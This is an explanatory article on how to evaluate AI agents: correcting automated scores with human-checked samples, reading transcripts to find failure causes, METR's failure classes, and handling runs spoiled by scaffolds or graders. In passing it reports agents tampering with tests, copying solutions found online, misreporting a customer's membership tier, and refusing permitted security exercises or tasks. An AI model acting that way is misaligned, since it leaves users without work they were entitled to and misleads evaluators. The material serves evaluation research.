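In the early penetration tests, people carried out the model's instructions. A second agent can now do that job. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure how well a model designs and interprets experiments, separately from how well it writes code. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher then plans the next experiment, and the two continue for up to 40 hours of compute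 on one GPU.

A separate model reviews each experiment description before it reaches the Coder, and another reviews each report before it reaches the Researcher. The human experts used the same Coder under the same limits, and nobody told the Coder whether its instructions came from a person or a model. Any difference between the results of people and models is therefore unlikely to come from their coding ability.

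The main result is a compute multiplier, the computing time the best human attempt needed to reach a certain score divided by the time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.30, so it needed less than half the computing time of the best human attempt. The 95% interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37), even with six attempts per task, because the model attempted only seven tasks (it refused the eighth) and multipliers often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks.

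Splitting the work could hide some ability, because the Researcher never sees the code and may not notice a bug in it. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn gave both jobs to Opus 4.8. Its multiplier was 0.80 when it did everything and 0.84 with the split. The two are statistically indistinguishable, but the interval for their ratio, 0.69 to 1.67, is wide enough that the true difference could be considerable. Because Opus 4.8 had both jobs, the check also couldn't show whether it tends to misread the way another company's model describes experiments.

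A capable executor may also supply some of the skill under test. In the login repair, if the model writes only "reject empty passwords" and the executor finds the right file and adds the condition in the right place, the executor has done much of the debugging. It is available at any hour and probably gives this help more consistently than a person would, but the score still depends on that executor. Jaffe and Sherburn likewise say that their multiplier could change with a different Coder.

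People still do part of the work in TasteVal. Each task took about 30 hours on average to design and build, and after the runs people confirm every submission that an auditing model flags as cheating. In the test with Opus 4.8, the split cost $190 per run, compared with $101 for a single agent.

### Correcting an automated score with a checked sample

Stage tests and fixed executors don't measure how often an agent completes a whole job by itself. To estimate that, the evaluator can run the agent unattended many times, grade every run with software, and have people check a small random sample. They read each sampled run after it finishes and decide whether it succeeded, so that the human and automated verdicts concern the same run.

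Suppose software grades 1,000 runs and passes 52% of them. People check a random 100. They overturn eight failures, perhaps because the grader rejected correctly rounded answers, and two passes in which the agent had tampered with a test. The net change is six more successes per 100 runs, so the corrected estimate is 58%. In symbols:

estimate = Ā + (1/n) Σ (Hᵢ − Aᵢ)

Ā is the pass rate over all N automated runs, and n is the number of checked runs. Aᵢ is the software's verdict on checked run i, and Hᵢ is the person's verdict on the same run, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

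The difference Hᵢ − Aᵢ is +1 in eight runs, −1 in two and 0 in the other 90. Its average is 0.06 and its variance is 0.10 − 0.06², or 0.0964. The variance of the human verdicts is 0.58 × 0.42, or 0.2436. Because the 100 checked runs are part of the 1,000, the variance of the estimate is:

Var(H)/N + Var(H − A) × (1/n − 1/N) = 0.2436/1,000 + 0.0964 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00111

The standard error is the square root of this, 3.3 percentage points. With the 100 checked runs alone, it would be √(0.2436/100), or 4.9 points.

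| Method | Estimate | Standard error in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 automated runs, uncorrected | 52% | 1.6 | 49% to 55% |
| 100 checked runs alone | 58% | 4.9 | 48% to 68% |
| Both combined | 58% | 3.3 | 51% to 65% |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong value. To match the precision of the combined estimate with checked runs alone, people would have to check about 220 runs. At 100 minutes per run, combining the samples saves about 200 hours of checking.

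Statisticians call this kind of design double sampling. Aaron Tenenbein worked it out for error-prone yes-or-no classifications in 1970. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave a more general version its current name. *ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) used it to evaluate systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, combining language models' verdicts with a small set of human labels. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) found that adding GPT-4's labels could help as much as collecting up to 50% more human labels. These studies evaluated single answers, which a person can check much faster than a long agent run.

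The method helps most when people and software rarely disagree. If people overturned 18 failures and 12 passes, the estimate would still be 58%, but its standard error would be 5.4 points, which is larger than it would be without the automated runs. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by giving the automated verdicts less weight when they predict the human ones poorly. Here, the best weight would reduce the standard error to 4.6 points.

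More automated runs would help very little in the original example. Even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 3.1 points, because the correction would still come from 100 human checks. Checking 400 of the 1,000 runs would reduce the standard error to 2.0 points.

The sample has to be random so that its average correction matches the average over all the runs, apart from chance. Checking only the failures overstates the score. In the example, people overturn 8 of every 48 failures, or 17%. A team that checked 100 failures and added 17 points to the whole score would report 69%. Applying the 17% only to the failures gives 60%, which is closer but still too high because nobody looked for false passes.

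Runs can have different chances of selection as long as the evaluator knows those chances and corrects for them. If the evaluator draws 64 failures and 36 passes at random and weights each group by its share of all runs, the standard error falls slightly, to 3.1 points. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues developed a version of this for language models in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024).

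When each task is run five times, a grader that rejects a correct answer once will probably do so in all five runs, so ten overturned verdicts might come from only two faulty tasks. The formula above treats the runs as independent, so it would make the estimate look more precise than it is. It is safer to spread the checks over as many tasks as possible and calculate the standard error from differences between tasks.

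Each model also needs its own checked sample, because one model may exploit the grader more often than another. If the estimates for two models each have a standard error of 3.3 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 4.7 points.

The calculation treats the human verdicts as correct. If all the checkers miss a certain kind of cheating, checking more runs won't remove the error. The corrected score still includes failures that the scaffold caused, because reading a failed run doesn't change its result.

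## Finding out what caused a failure

Telling scaffold failures from model failures requires reading transcripts. The reader reconstructs what the model saw, finds the first error the model didn't recover from, works out which part of the system caused that error, and asks whether a general fix exists. The order matters because a reader who doesn't notice that the scaffold cut off a file will blame the model for ignoring the missing part.

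### Choosing transcripts

Few teams can read every run. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading some passes as well as failures, and short runs as well as long ones. It also suggests looking at runs that stopped near a limit, successes after suspiciously few steps, and models that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. METR also suggests checking tasks whose scores vary wildly, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten. Such variation could mean that the instructions have two plausible readings or that the software sometimes crashes.

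Selecting runs by these warning signs helps a reader discover faults but exaggerates how common they are. Estimating a rate takes a random sample.

### Reading one transcript

A log viewer may not show exactly what the model saw. Someone reading the log needs the actual request sent to the model at each turn, including every layer of instructions and the tool results as the scaffold shortened them. In UK AISI's scaffold, the model received its earlier messages at each turn but not its earlier reasoning. A reader who finds a good plan in the logged reasoning might wonder why the model abandoned it, when the model could no longer see it. The request can also contain information the model was not meant to have. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour, contained a file path with the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in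 a test.

Annotators commonly find the decisive error in one of two ways. In *AgentRx* (2026), they read forward and mark every error, including those the agent later corrects, then pick the earliest error in the causal chain that the agent doesn't recover from. In *CodeTracer* (2026), they work backward from the failing test to the step that produced the failure, then to what led to that step, and stop when the earlier steps contain no error or the cause lies outside the agent's decisions. Working backward is quicker when a specific test fails, but reading forward is better at catching omissions, such as an instruction the agent never acted on.

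"Unrecovered" means only that nobody observed a recovery, as *Failure as a Process* (2026) points out. An agent that hit a time limit might have recovered later. Evaluators also need a rule for judging repeated attempts. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) counts a first unsuccessful query as legitimate exploration, but counts repeating it after the same result as an error. Under that rule, GPT-4o's repeated requests for page 0 in ComtradeBench would be the model's errors, even though the service's message had wrongly suggested trying again.

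The decisive error can come long before anything looks wrong. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" on the chat program's administration page, sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Someone who read only the end of this transcript might blame the environment because the colleague never replied.

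In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the median error occurred 18% of the way through. For 88 of those runs, people had already marked the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. A language model then annotated the runs by looking for the earliest error that led to the failure, and it chose an earlier step in 37 of the 88. Both answers can be right because the definitions differ, so evaluators should choose a definition before they start reading. Some runs have no decisive step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) calls these diffuse failures and leaves them out of its analysis of first mistakes.

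Once the reader has found the error, the surrounding steps usually suggest where it came from:

| In the transcript | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A valid tool call, then a parsing error | Scaffold | Run the call by hand |
| "Command not found" or a timeout | Environment, unless the model invented the tool | Compare with the tools the instructions promised |
| The run stops in the middle of an action | Evaluation harness or model provider | Look for limits, crashes and content filters in the raw log |
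| Sensible finished work with a failing grade | Grader or task | Have someone judge the work without the answer key |
| The model contradicts a result from a tool | Model | Confirm that the result was in its next prompt |

Even careful annotators can miss the software's part in a failure if their form has no place to record it. In the runs where a content filter stopped the directing agent and the scaffold invented a final answer, annotators had to name a responsible agent and step. In 21 of 25 such runs, they blamed an agent other than the directing agent. That agent may well have made a mistake earlier, but someone using only the labels would not learn about the crash.

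Other failures occur when two parts work on their own but not together. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. In two of the scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, the agent's build of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) differed from the grader's. In 13 runs, the agent recompiled a module with its own build of Node, and the grader then crashed on that module. These runs count as failures, although the crash is not evidence that the code was wrong.

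Thirteen runs out of 5,778 hardly affect the overall results, and the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in this study. But five of the 13 came from one model, Kimi K3, running in Pi, and those five account for almost 0.8 percentage points of that pair's score. Someone who read only the agent's steps might find nothing wrong, because the fault appears only when the grader runs.

### METR's three classes of failure

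Knowing which part caused a failure doesn't settle whether the failure reflects a limit on what the model could do. METR therefore classifies failures by how easily someone could fix them:

| Class | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug fix, a small change to the scaffold or a little training removes it on nearly any set of tasks | The scaffold cuts off the instructions; the model refuses; the agent submits unchecked work with plenty of budget left |
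| Real | No obvious fix, and it's unclear whether more work would help | The model misunderstands a tricky technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in the prompt |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix for this task might cause problems on others | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; it uses one tool too often |

METR's classes of "real" and "spurious" failures don't correspond to parts of the system. A refusal comes from the model, but METR counts it as spurious because a little training would probably remove it. A failure caused by the scaffold can count as real if designing a good enough tool would take a lot of work.

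Suppose the model in the login repair submits its edit without running the tests. If a standing reminder to check its work would fix this on nearly any task, the failure is spurious. If the model runs the tests but misunderstands the error message, the failure is probably real. If it uses up its budget writing new tests for every function in the project, it has made a tradeoff that might have worked on another task.

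Bugs in the agent's code, the task or the infrastructure are always spurious. METR gives three further tests for whether a model's habit is spurious: an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to identify it accurately, and it recurs in mostly the same direction. For example, a model that always expects tasks to be easier than they are has a spurious problem, while one that overestimates token use on some tasks and underestimates it on others has a real one.

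A failure caused by missing knowledge is spurious if the same note in every prompt would supply that knowledge, such as the current date or an explanation of how the tools work. The failure is real if each task would need its own note.

The requirement that a person without expertise could spot the habit is now a better test than the GPT-4 test. METR chose a model that could recognise simple, repeated mistakes, but current models can also recognise many mistakes that only an expert would notice. Replacing GPT-4 with one of them would misclassify many real failures as spurious.

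When a browser tool misreads a website, the type of failure depends on how general the fix can be. If the only fix is extra code for that page, METR treats the failure as a tradeoff, even though it looks like a bug, because adding such code could fit the scaffold to the test. If the tool misreads every site with a certain kind of menu, a general repair is possible and the failure is spurious, as bugs always are. The transcript alone can't show which case applies, but the reader can find out by trying the tool on other sites.

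A run that exceeds the model's context limit, the amount of text it can take in at once, could belong to any of the three classes. If someone set the limit too low by mistake, the failure is spurious. If the scaffold keeps too much old output, METR calls the failure a tradeoff, because cutting more could remove something another task needs. If nobody knows how to compress the task's essential information enough to fit, the failure is real.

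That last judgement can change as software improves. OpenAI's general settings for keeping reasoning and summarising old messages, described earlier, nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. An evaluator without those settings could reasonably have called the same failures real. It therefore helps to record, with each classification, which fixes the evaluator tried and when.

METR said that it hadn't experimentally confirmed that the three classes are natural clusters or that failures in them behave as it expects. Nobody seems to have published a direct test since. Later guides have adopted the idea without testing it. UK AISI suggests spurious failure as one possible definition of a problem in a transcript, and Dubois and colleagues list spurious failures among the signs of a faulty environment.

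A fairly simple direct test would be to classify a set of failures, develop fixes on different tasks, and then rerun the failed tasks with those fixes. If the classes work as METR expects, most spurious failures should disappear and most real ones should remain. In the meantime, METR requires evaluators to write down what happened and why in every failed test run, which at least lets outsiders dispute the classification.

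### Refusals and resignation in UK AISI's transcripts

UK AISI's study of hacking exercises shows how much researchers can learn from reading transcripts without such a rerun. It covered nine models that two developers released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model attempted every exercise ten times, and many of the transcripts are longer than 10,000 words. The researchers first read transcripts of failed attempts at ten tasks, looking for signs of bugs or poor elicitation. They then used message counts, keyword searches and a language model to measure how common those signs were.

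Reading the transcripts showed that a model the study calls B4 often refused by typing an apology into the tool for submitting answers. Message counts then showed that about 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. B4 called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. It refused about three times as often as B5, which seems to be the agent with the 10% refusal rate in the AI Security Institute's shorter summary.

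Other models worked for a while and then gave up. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for help, or wrote instructions for someone else to follow. On ten unsolved tasks the researchers scanned, such statements appeared in 20% to 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3. Whenever a model stopped calling tools, the scaffold sent it a prompt to continue. These prompts accumulated in the model's context and may have made its work worse.

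The researchers didn't fix these problems and rerun the tasks, so they couldn't say how much the problems had lowered the pass rates. They thought B4 might have done much better without them. The size of the effect depends on which attempts B4 refused, because UK AISI counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds.

Suppose a model gets ten attempts at each task and succeeds in 20% of the attempts it doesn't refuse. With no refusals, it would solve 89% of tasks at least once. If it refuses 30% of attempts at random, that share falls to 78%. If it refuses every attempt at 30% of the tasks, the share falls to 62%.

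B4's refusals may have been concentrated in certain tasks. In seven of ten sampled attempts, each at a different task, it hardly used the command line or Python. But no model solved any of those ten tasks, so refusing them may have had little effect on B4's results.

The effect of giving up is even harder to estimate. An agent that stops trying might have succeeded if it had continued, or it may have already run out of ideas, and the transcripts look similar in both cases. Rerunning the tasks with a different prompt telling the agent to continue would help distinguish them.

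### Faulty tasks in τ-bench Airline

A refusal is at least visible in the transcript. When the task itself is faulty, the agent may do everything right and still fail. Kirgis and colleagues looked for such cases in τ-bench Airline using a measure called pass∧5, the chance that an agent solves a task in all of five independent attempts, averaged over tasks. If an agent made nᵢ attempts at task i and succeeded in cᵢ of them, the estimate over T tasks is:

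pass∧5 = (1/T) Σ C(cᵢ, 5) / C(nᵢ, 5)

C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts out of n. The measure is strict, since an agent that solves each task 80% of the time scores only 33% (0.8⁵).

The researchers treated a task as suspicious if its success rate was below 5% or if more capable agents did relatively worse on it. Two language models then read the transcripts and answer keys without seeing the verdicts, and the researchers checked every task by hand.

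The written rules allowed the language models to blame the task only if the agent had obeyed the airline's policy and reasonably followed the customer's wishes, and a fault in the answer key, database or instructions best explained the failure. If the agent made its own mistake on a faulty task, the models had to count that run against the agent.

Of the 25 faulty tasks, nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. In one task, a customer's date of birth in the answer key didn't match the one the tool returned.

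Removing the faulty tasks nearly doubled the average pass∧5, so the original score understated agents' reliability on the sound tasks by nearly half. Since the faulty tasks made up exactly half of the benchmark, the two averages imply a pass∧5 of only about 1.6% on them.

Some of that difference probably comes from how the team found the tasks, since a search that starts with tasks almost every agent fails tends to find hard ones. Repairing the tasks and running them again would be a fairer test.

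Still, most of the faults have independent support. A team at Amazon had reviewed the same benchmark, and Kirgis and colleagues learned of that review only after finishing their own analysis. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues had also flagged.

### Why successes need reading too

Reading only the failed runs would correct scores only upward. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. METR graded the agent's code with the maintainers' tests, which the agent couldn't see. The code passed 38% of the time, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 19 points.

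METR then reviewed 15 submissions, each for a different task, and found none that a project could merge as it was. Four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one still had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that fixing a passing submission would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task.

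Four passing submissions from an early-2025 model can't establish a general rate, and both projects have unusually high standards. METR also noted that prompts written for each project might close some of the gap, in which case missing documentation could be, in METR's terms, a tradeoff rather than a real limit. However, later evidence also found a gap. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 METR study in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions to SWE-bench tasks.

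Transcripts also show how the agent got its answer. In several of METR's runs, the agent found the maintainers' finished solution online. A test of the submitted code would have passed these runs, but METR excluded them.

In customer service, an agent can leave the database correct but mislead the customer. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a success corrupt if the agent broke a rule on the way to the right result. They had GPT-5 reread τ-bench runs against six requirements. The agent had to follow the company's policy, describe the policy correctly, do what it claimed to have done, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. Failing any one of them turned a success into a failure:

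| Model | Retail, original | Retail, regraded | Airline, original | Airline, regraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the original successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. Mistral originally scored higher than Kimi on retail tasks, but scored lower after regrading.

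In one corrupt success, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her record, which listed her as a regular member, but described her as Gold when it passed the case to a human colleague. The grader checked only that the agent looked up the record and left the database unchanged, so it gave full marks.

The regrading counts a small misstatement about baggage as much as an unauthorised refund, so the percentages don't measure how often successes would cause serious harm. GPT-5 also judged its own transcripts, and Dubois and colleagues warn that language models sometimes favour their own outputs. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged as corrupt, and agreed with 94% to 95% of the flags for each model. But that check couldn't show whether GPT-5 had missed violations in other runs or been lenient towards itself.

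Sometimes the software causes a success by accident. In another airline run, the agent correctly refused to cancel or change a customer's ticket and offered to book a new flight instead. The simulated customer accepted, but its message also contained the marker that ends the conversation, so the run ended before the agent could make the booking. The grader recorded a success because the database hadn't changed, and it would have recorded a failure if the agent had made this legitimate booking.

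Kirgis and colleagues found a different weakness in apparently reliable agents. They looked at 13 sound τ-bench tasks in which the simulated customer presses for an exception to the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass∧5 scores, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy about four times as often.

### How far to trust scanners and readers

Scanners, which are programs that search transcripts for a pattern, can cover far more runs than people can. UK AISI paid about £30 to have a language model look for one kind of statement in 90 long transcripts of failed attempts. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts for one kind of statement would cost about £2,100, and probably less because successful runs tend to be shorter. The researchers got more reliable results by scanning one message at a time than by scanning whole transcripts.

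Scanners detect explicit behaviour well. Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals using keywords such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed refusals that were worded differently. They then had a language model sort transcripts into four levels of refusal. On 400 human-labelled samples, the model detected refusals with an F₁ score of 0.998 and chose the right level 99.0% of the time.

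Those figures are probably optimistic for new transcripts, because a single researcher supplied the labels and the team rewrote one of the definitions after reviewing the results. The paper is also inconsistent about which model it tested, naming GPT-5 in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next.

Finding the cause of a failure is harder. Kirgis and colleagues compared the two language models' results with their own list of 25 faulty τ-bench tasks. GPT-5 found 23 of them but also flagged 12 tasks that weren't on the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and flagged nine that weren't. The researchers compiled the list after seeing the automated results, so these figures may somewhat overstate how well the models find faults.

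Dan and colleagues used a language model to decide whether the tested model or the task caused each failure on SWE-Bench Pro. This scan flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that a separate comparison of instructions and tests had missed. In one task, two agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". Engineers then examined all 200 tasks that either method had flagged and rejected the flags on 45 of them. Such scans are therefore useful for deciding what people should read, but people still need to check the flags.

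Checking flagged runs matters most when the fault is rare. Suppose a scanner flags 95% of runs that have a particular scaffold fault and 5% of runs that don't. If 2% of all runs have the fault, only 28% of the flagged runs will have it.

Human readers disagree too. Researchers often measure their agreement with κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each reader labels 90% of runs as failures, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Actual agreement of 91% would give a κ of only 0.5.

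*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports agreement on tasks that span several desktop applications, and *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* does so for long tasks more generally. *CodeTracer* covers coding, while *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) covers both customer service and SWE-Bench Pro:

| Runs | What the readers judged | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop applications | Whether the run succeeded | 0.77 to 0.88 |
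| Long tasks | Whether the run contains a mistake | 0.77 |
| Long tasks | Which step is the first mistake | 0.73 |
| Coding | Which step is critical | 0.73 |
| Customer service | Which step is critical | 0.91 |
| Customer service | Category of error | 0.41 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Which step is critical | 0.67 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Category of error | 0.38 |

Readers agree fairly well about where a run went wrong but much less about what kind of error it was. Even the 0.67 overstates their agreement, because *TRAJDEBUG* kept only SWE-Bench Pro runs in which at least two of three readers chose the same critical step.

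Reviewers may agree more often when they have fewer categories to choose from. Kirgis and colleagues and the Amazon team only had to decide whether each τ-bench task was faulty, and they agreed on 41 of 50 (κ = 0.64). They still disagreed on nine, nearly a fifth of the benchmark. At least two people should therefore classify a sample of runs independently, using rules they wrote beforehand, and discuss any runs they classify differently.

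## Handling runs that the scaffold or grader spoiled

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. Forty pass and 60 fail, and reviewers agree that the scaffold caused 20 of the failures. The evaluator can leave those 20 as failures, exclude them, fix the fault and run them again, patch the damage and let each run continue, or count them as successes. The agent's score can range from 40% to 60% depending on that choice.

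### What each remedy assumes

Counting the spoiled runs as failures gives 40 passes out of 100, or 40%. This is the right score for a company that will use the agent with the same faulty scaffold. It is an accurate estimate of what the model could do with a working scaffold only if the model would have failed all 20 spoiled runs anyway.

Excluding the 20 spoiled runs gives 40 passes out of 80, or 50%. This assumes that the spoiled runs would have passed as often as the others, which is often wrong because long runs give a scaffold more chances to fail. Suppose half of the runs are on short tasks and half on long ones, and the scaffold spoils 2 short runs and 18 long ones. Of the remaining runs, the agent passes 36 of 48 short ones (75%) and 4 of 32 long ones (12.5%). The total is still 40 out of 80, but the two pass rates average only 44%. Evaluators can avoid this error by calculating a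 pass rate for each task and then averaging over tasks, unless a task has lost all its runs.

Counting the 20 as successes gives 60%, the score if the model would have passed every one of them. It is an upper limit.

Fixing the fault and rerunning the 20 spoiled runs replaces the assumption with a measurement. If a share r of the reruns pass, the score is (40 + 20r)/100, which is 45% if a quarter pass and 55% if three quarters do.

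Patching means repairing the damage where it occurred, for example by restoring the missing part of a file, and continuing the run from there. It saves a lot of time when the fault comes late in a long run, but the evaluator needs a copy of the environment and the conversation saved at that moment. It also works only if the fault hasn't already misled the model. In the login repair, if the scaffold cut off the instructions at the start, restoring them at step 30 would leave 29 steps of work based on incomplete instructions.

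METR's guidelines tie the remedy to the class of failure. For a spurious failure, evaluators may fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the problem and continue the run, or count the run as a success. The guidelines don't list excluding the run as an option. Evaluators leave real failures in the score after a good-faith attempt to reduce them on a separate set of development tasks. They can treat a tradeoff failure as spurious, or try to reduce such failures on the development tasks and leave the rest in the score. They can stop this work once they have dealt with the five biggest causes of failure and new kinds keep appearing. They may also patch over a real failure, but only if they decide to do so on the development tasks and then do the same in the test.

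METR therefore accepts a 60% score and a rerun score of 45% as equally valid results for the same agent. The extra 15 points are a safety margin for someone estimating risk, but an error for a buyer comparing two products.

### Choosing which runs to repeat

Rerunning only the failures can make the score too high. Suppose the fault touched 30 of the 100 runs, and 10 of those passed anyway. In the 70 untouched runs, the agent passed 30, or 43%. If the evaluator fixes the scaffold and reruns only the 20 failures, and 43% of them pass, the score rises to about 49%. If the evaluator reruns all 30 and they pass at the same rate, the score is 43%. The selective rerun scores higher because it keeps the runs that passed by chance and gives only the failures another try.

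A fault that always ends the run causes the opposite error. In the earlier 50-step example, scaffold faults as frequent as the model's own errors cut the success rate from 60.5% to 36.6% and cause about half of the failures. Rerunning only the spoiled runs raises the score only to 55.8%, and excluding them raises it only to 53.6%.

Both figures are too low because the scaffold could only spoil runs in which the model had not yet made a fatal mistake. A fresh run starts from the first step, so it can fail at steps the old run had already passed. Patching the run keeps that progress, so it gives 60.5% on average.

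Fixing the scaffold and repeating the whole set of runs avoids both errors but requires a second evaluation. When that is too expensive, patching is better for faults that occur partway through a run, as long as the model hasn't acted on bad information. For a fault present from the start, such as missing instructions, the evaluator should rerun every affected run, including those that passed.

### Passes the agent didn't earn

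Now suppose that 5 of the 40 passes were undeserved, perhaps because the agent found the answer online. An evaluator who reads only the failures will miss them:

| Treatment of the 20 spoiled runs | Score with all 40 passes | Score with five passes turned into failures |
|---|---|---|
| Leave as failures | 40% | 35% |
| Rerun, and a quarter pass | 45% | 40% |
| Exclude | 50% | 44% |
| Rerun, and three quarters pass | 55% | 50% |
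| Count as successes | 60% | 55% |

If the evaluator excludes spoiled runs, reading only the failures raises the original score by 10 points, while reading all the runs raises it by about 4. If the evaluator corrected only the passes, the score would fall.

Counting an undeserved pass as a failure also assumes that the agent couldn't have solved the task honestly. Excluding the five runs as well would give 35 out of 75, or 47%. To find out what the agent would have done, the evaluator has to remove the shortcut and run the task again.

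### Who benefits from a judgement call

The person who decides which runs the scaffold spoiled may prefer a certain result. Under METR's guidelines, researchers' discretion to exclude or repeat runs should not reduce the total score. METR treats a significant drop after such changes as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities makes it easier to release a model, which can give a developer a reason to lower the score. If a model passes 40 of 100 runs, repairing and rerunning 20 of the failed runs can't lower its score, because even if they all fail again, it stays at 40%. A drop therefore means that someone removed or repeated runs that had passed. For example, a developer could blame an infrastructure problem for 10 of the passes and rerun them. If only five pass again, the score falls to 35%.

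A developer selling a model has the opposite incentive, and METR's rule doesn't restrain it. If every run has an independent 40% chance of passing, repeating each failure once raises the expected score to 64% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4) without fixing anything. The gain would be smaller if the agent always passed some tasks and always failed others, but it would rarely be zero. This can happen without dishonesty, because an engineer who investigates every disappointing result and no pleasing ones will find more reasons to rerun failures than passes.

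METR's rule can also hinder a legitimate correction. Removing the five undeserved passes lowers the score, which looks the same as gaming to an outsider. When a model seems to have memorised a task, METR asks evaluators to collect specific evidence before they exclude a high score.

Setting the rules before the test deals with both incentives. Each rule should specify an observable sign of a fault, the remedy and the maximum number of reruns. For example, a rule could allow one rerun for any run whose first prompt lacks the last line of the instructions, with the new result replacing the old one whatever it is. Someone who doesn't know the grades can apply the rule to passes and failures alike. This prevents a developer who wants a low score from picking out passes to repeat, or one who wants a high score from repeatedly rerunning failures.

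When evaluators find a fault they didn't foresee, they can write a rule for it, search every run of every model they are comparing, and publish the original score beside the corrected one. METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, to see whether the score is plausible.

Under METR's procedure, an outside reviewer checks some of this work by reading the test transcripts and confirming that each run counted as a failure has an explanation and belongs to a permitted category. This protects against unfairly low scores, but the reviewer would also have to read the passing runs to catch unfairly high ones.

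### When the fault is in the grading

A grading fault is usually the easiest to repair. If the agent's final work still exists, the evaluator can grade it again without guessing what the model would have done. Regrading may not be enough if the task showed the agent a score while it worked, because a wrong score may have changed its next step.

METR's time-horizon measurements include HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. Kirgis and colleagues report that a bug in HCAST's scoring understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. If that is a relative shortfall, the correct result was about 19% higher than the published one (1/0.84). An error of that size can affect a comparison between models with similar scores, particularly if the bug affected them unequally.

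Corrections can also lower results. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted a curve to its data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fix cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. The fix is consistent with the rule about discretion because nobody chose which runs to change.

Regrading may not be enough if the tasks themselves are faulty. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53. These tasks generally had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on, or had scoring errors. METR then re-estimated time horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before and published them under the new version number. Some of the other models were no longer publicly available, so nobody outside the companies that made them can repeat those tests.

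METR changed its evaluation infrastructure at the same time, which made the effect of the repairs harder to isolate. It therefore ran five models on the old tasks using both the old and new infrastructure. Two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the old infrastructure. METR concluded that the infrastructure explained a fairly small share of the changes in its estimates and that most came from the new set of tasks and random noise. Evaluators who rerun tasks to measure the effect of a repair should keep everything else the same.

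### Two corrections to CORE-Bench

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% in two steps, which the benchmark's maintainers describe in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. First, Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who reported the grading faults, replaced the maintainers' standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Claude Code, which raised the score to 78% with the original grading. The maintainers then corrected the grading by hand, which raised the score to 95%.

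The exact scores on the maintainers' leaderboard are 42.22% in *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and 77.78% in *Claude Code*. These correspond to 19 and 35 of 45 tasks, so the new scaffold added 16 passes. After the regrading, Opus 4.5 passed 42 of the 44 remaining tasks, seven more than before it.

The grading went wrong partly because of how the maintainers set the acceptable answers. They ran each task by hand three times and accepted any number within a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the result of another run. With three results, the standard interval extends about five standard deviations on either side of their average. But if all three results are identical, the standard deviation is zero, and the grader accepts only that exact number.

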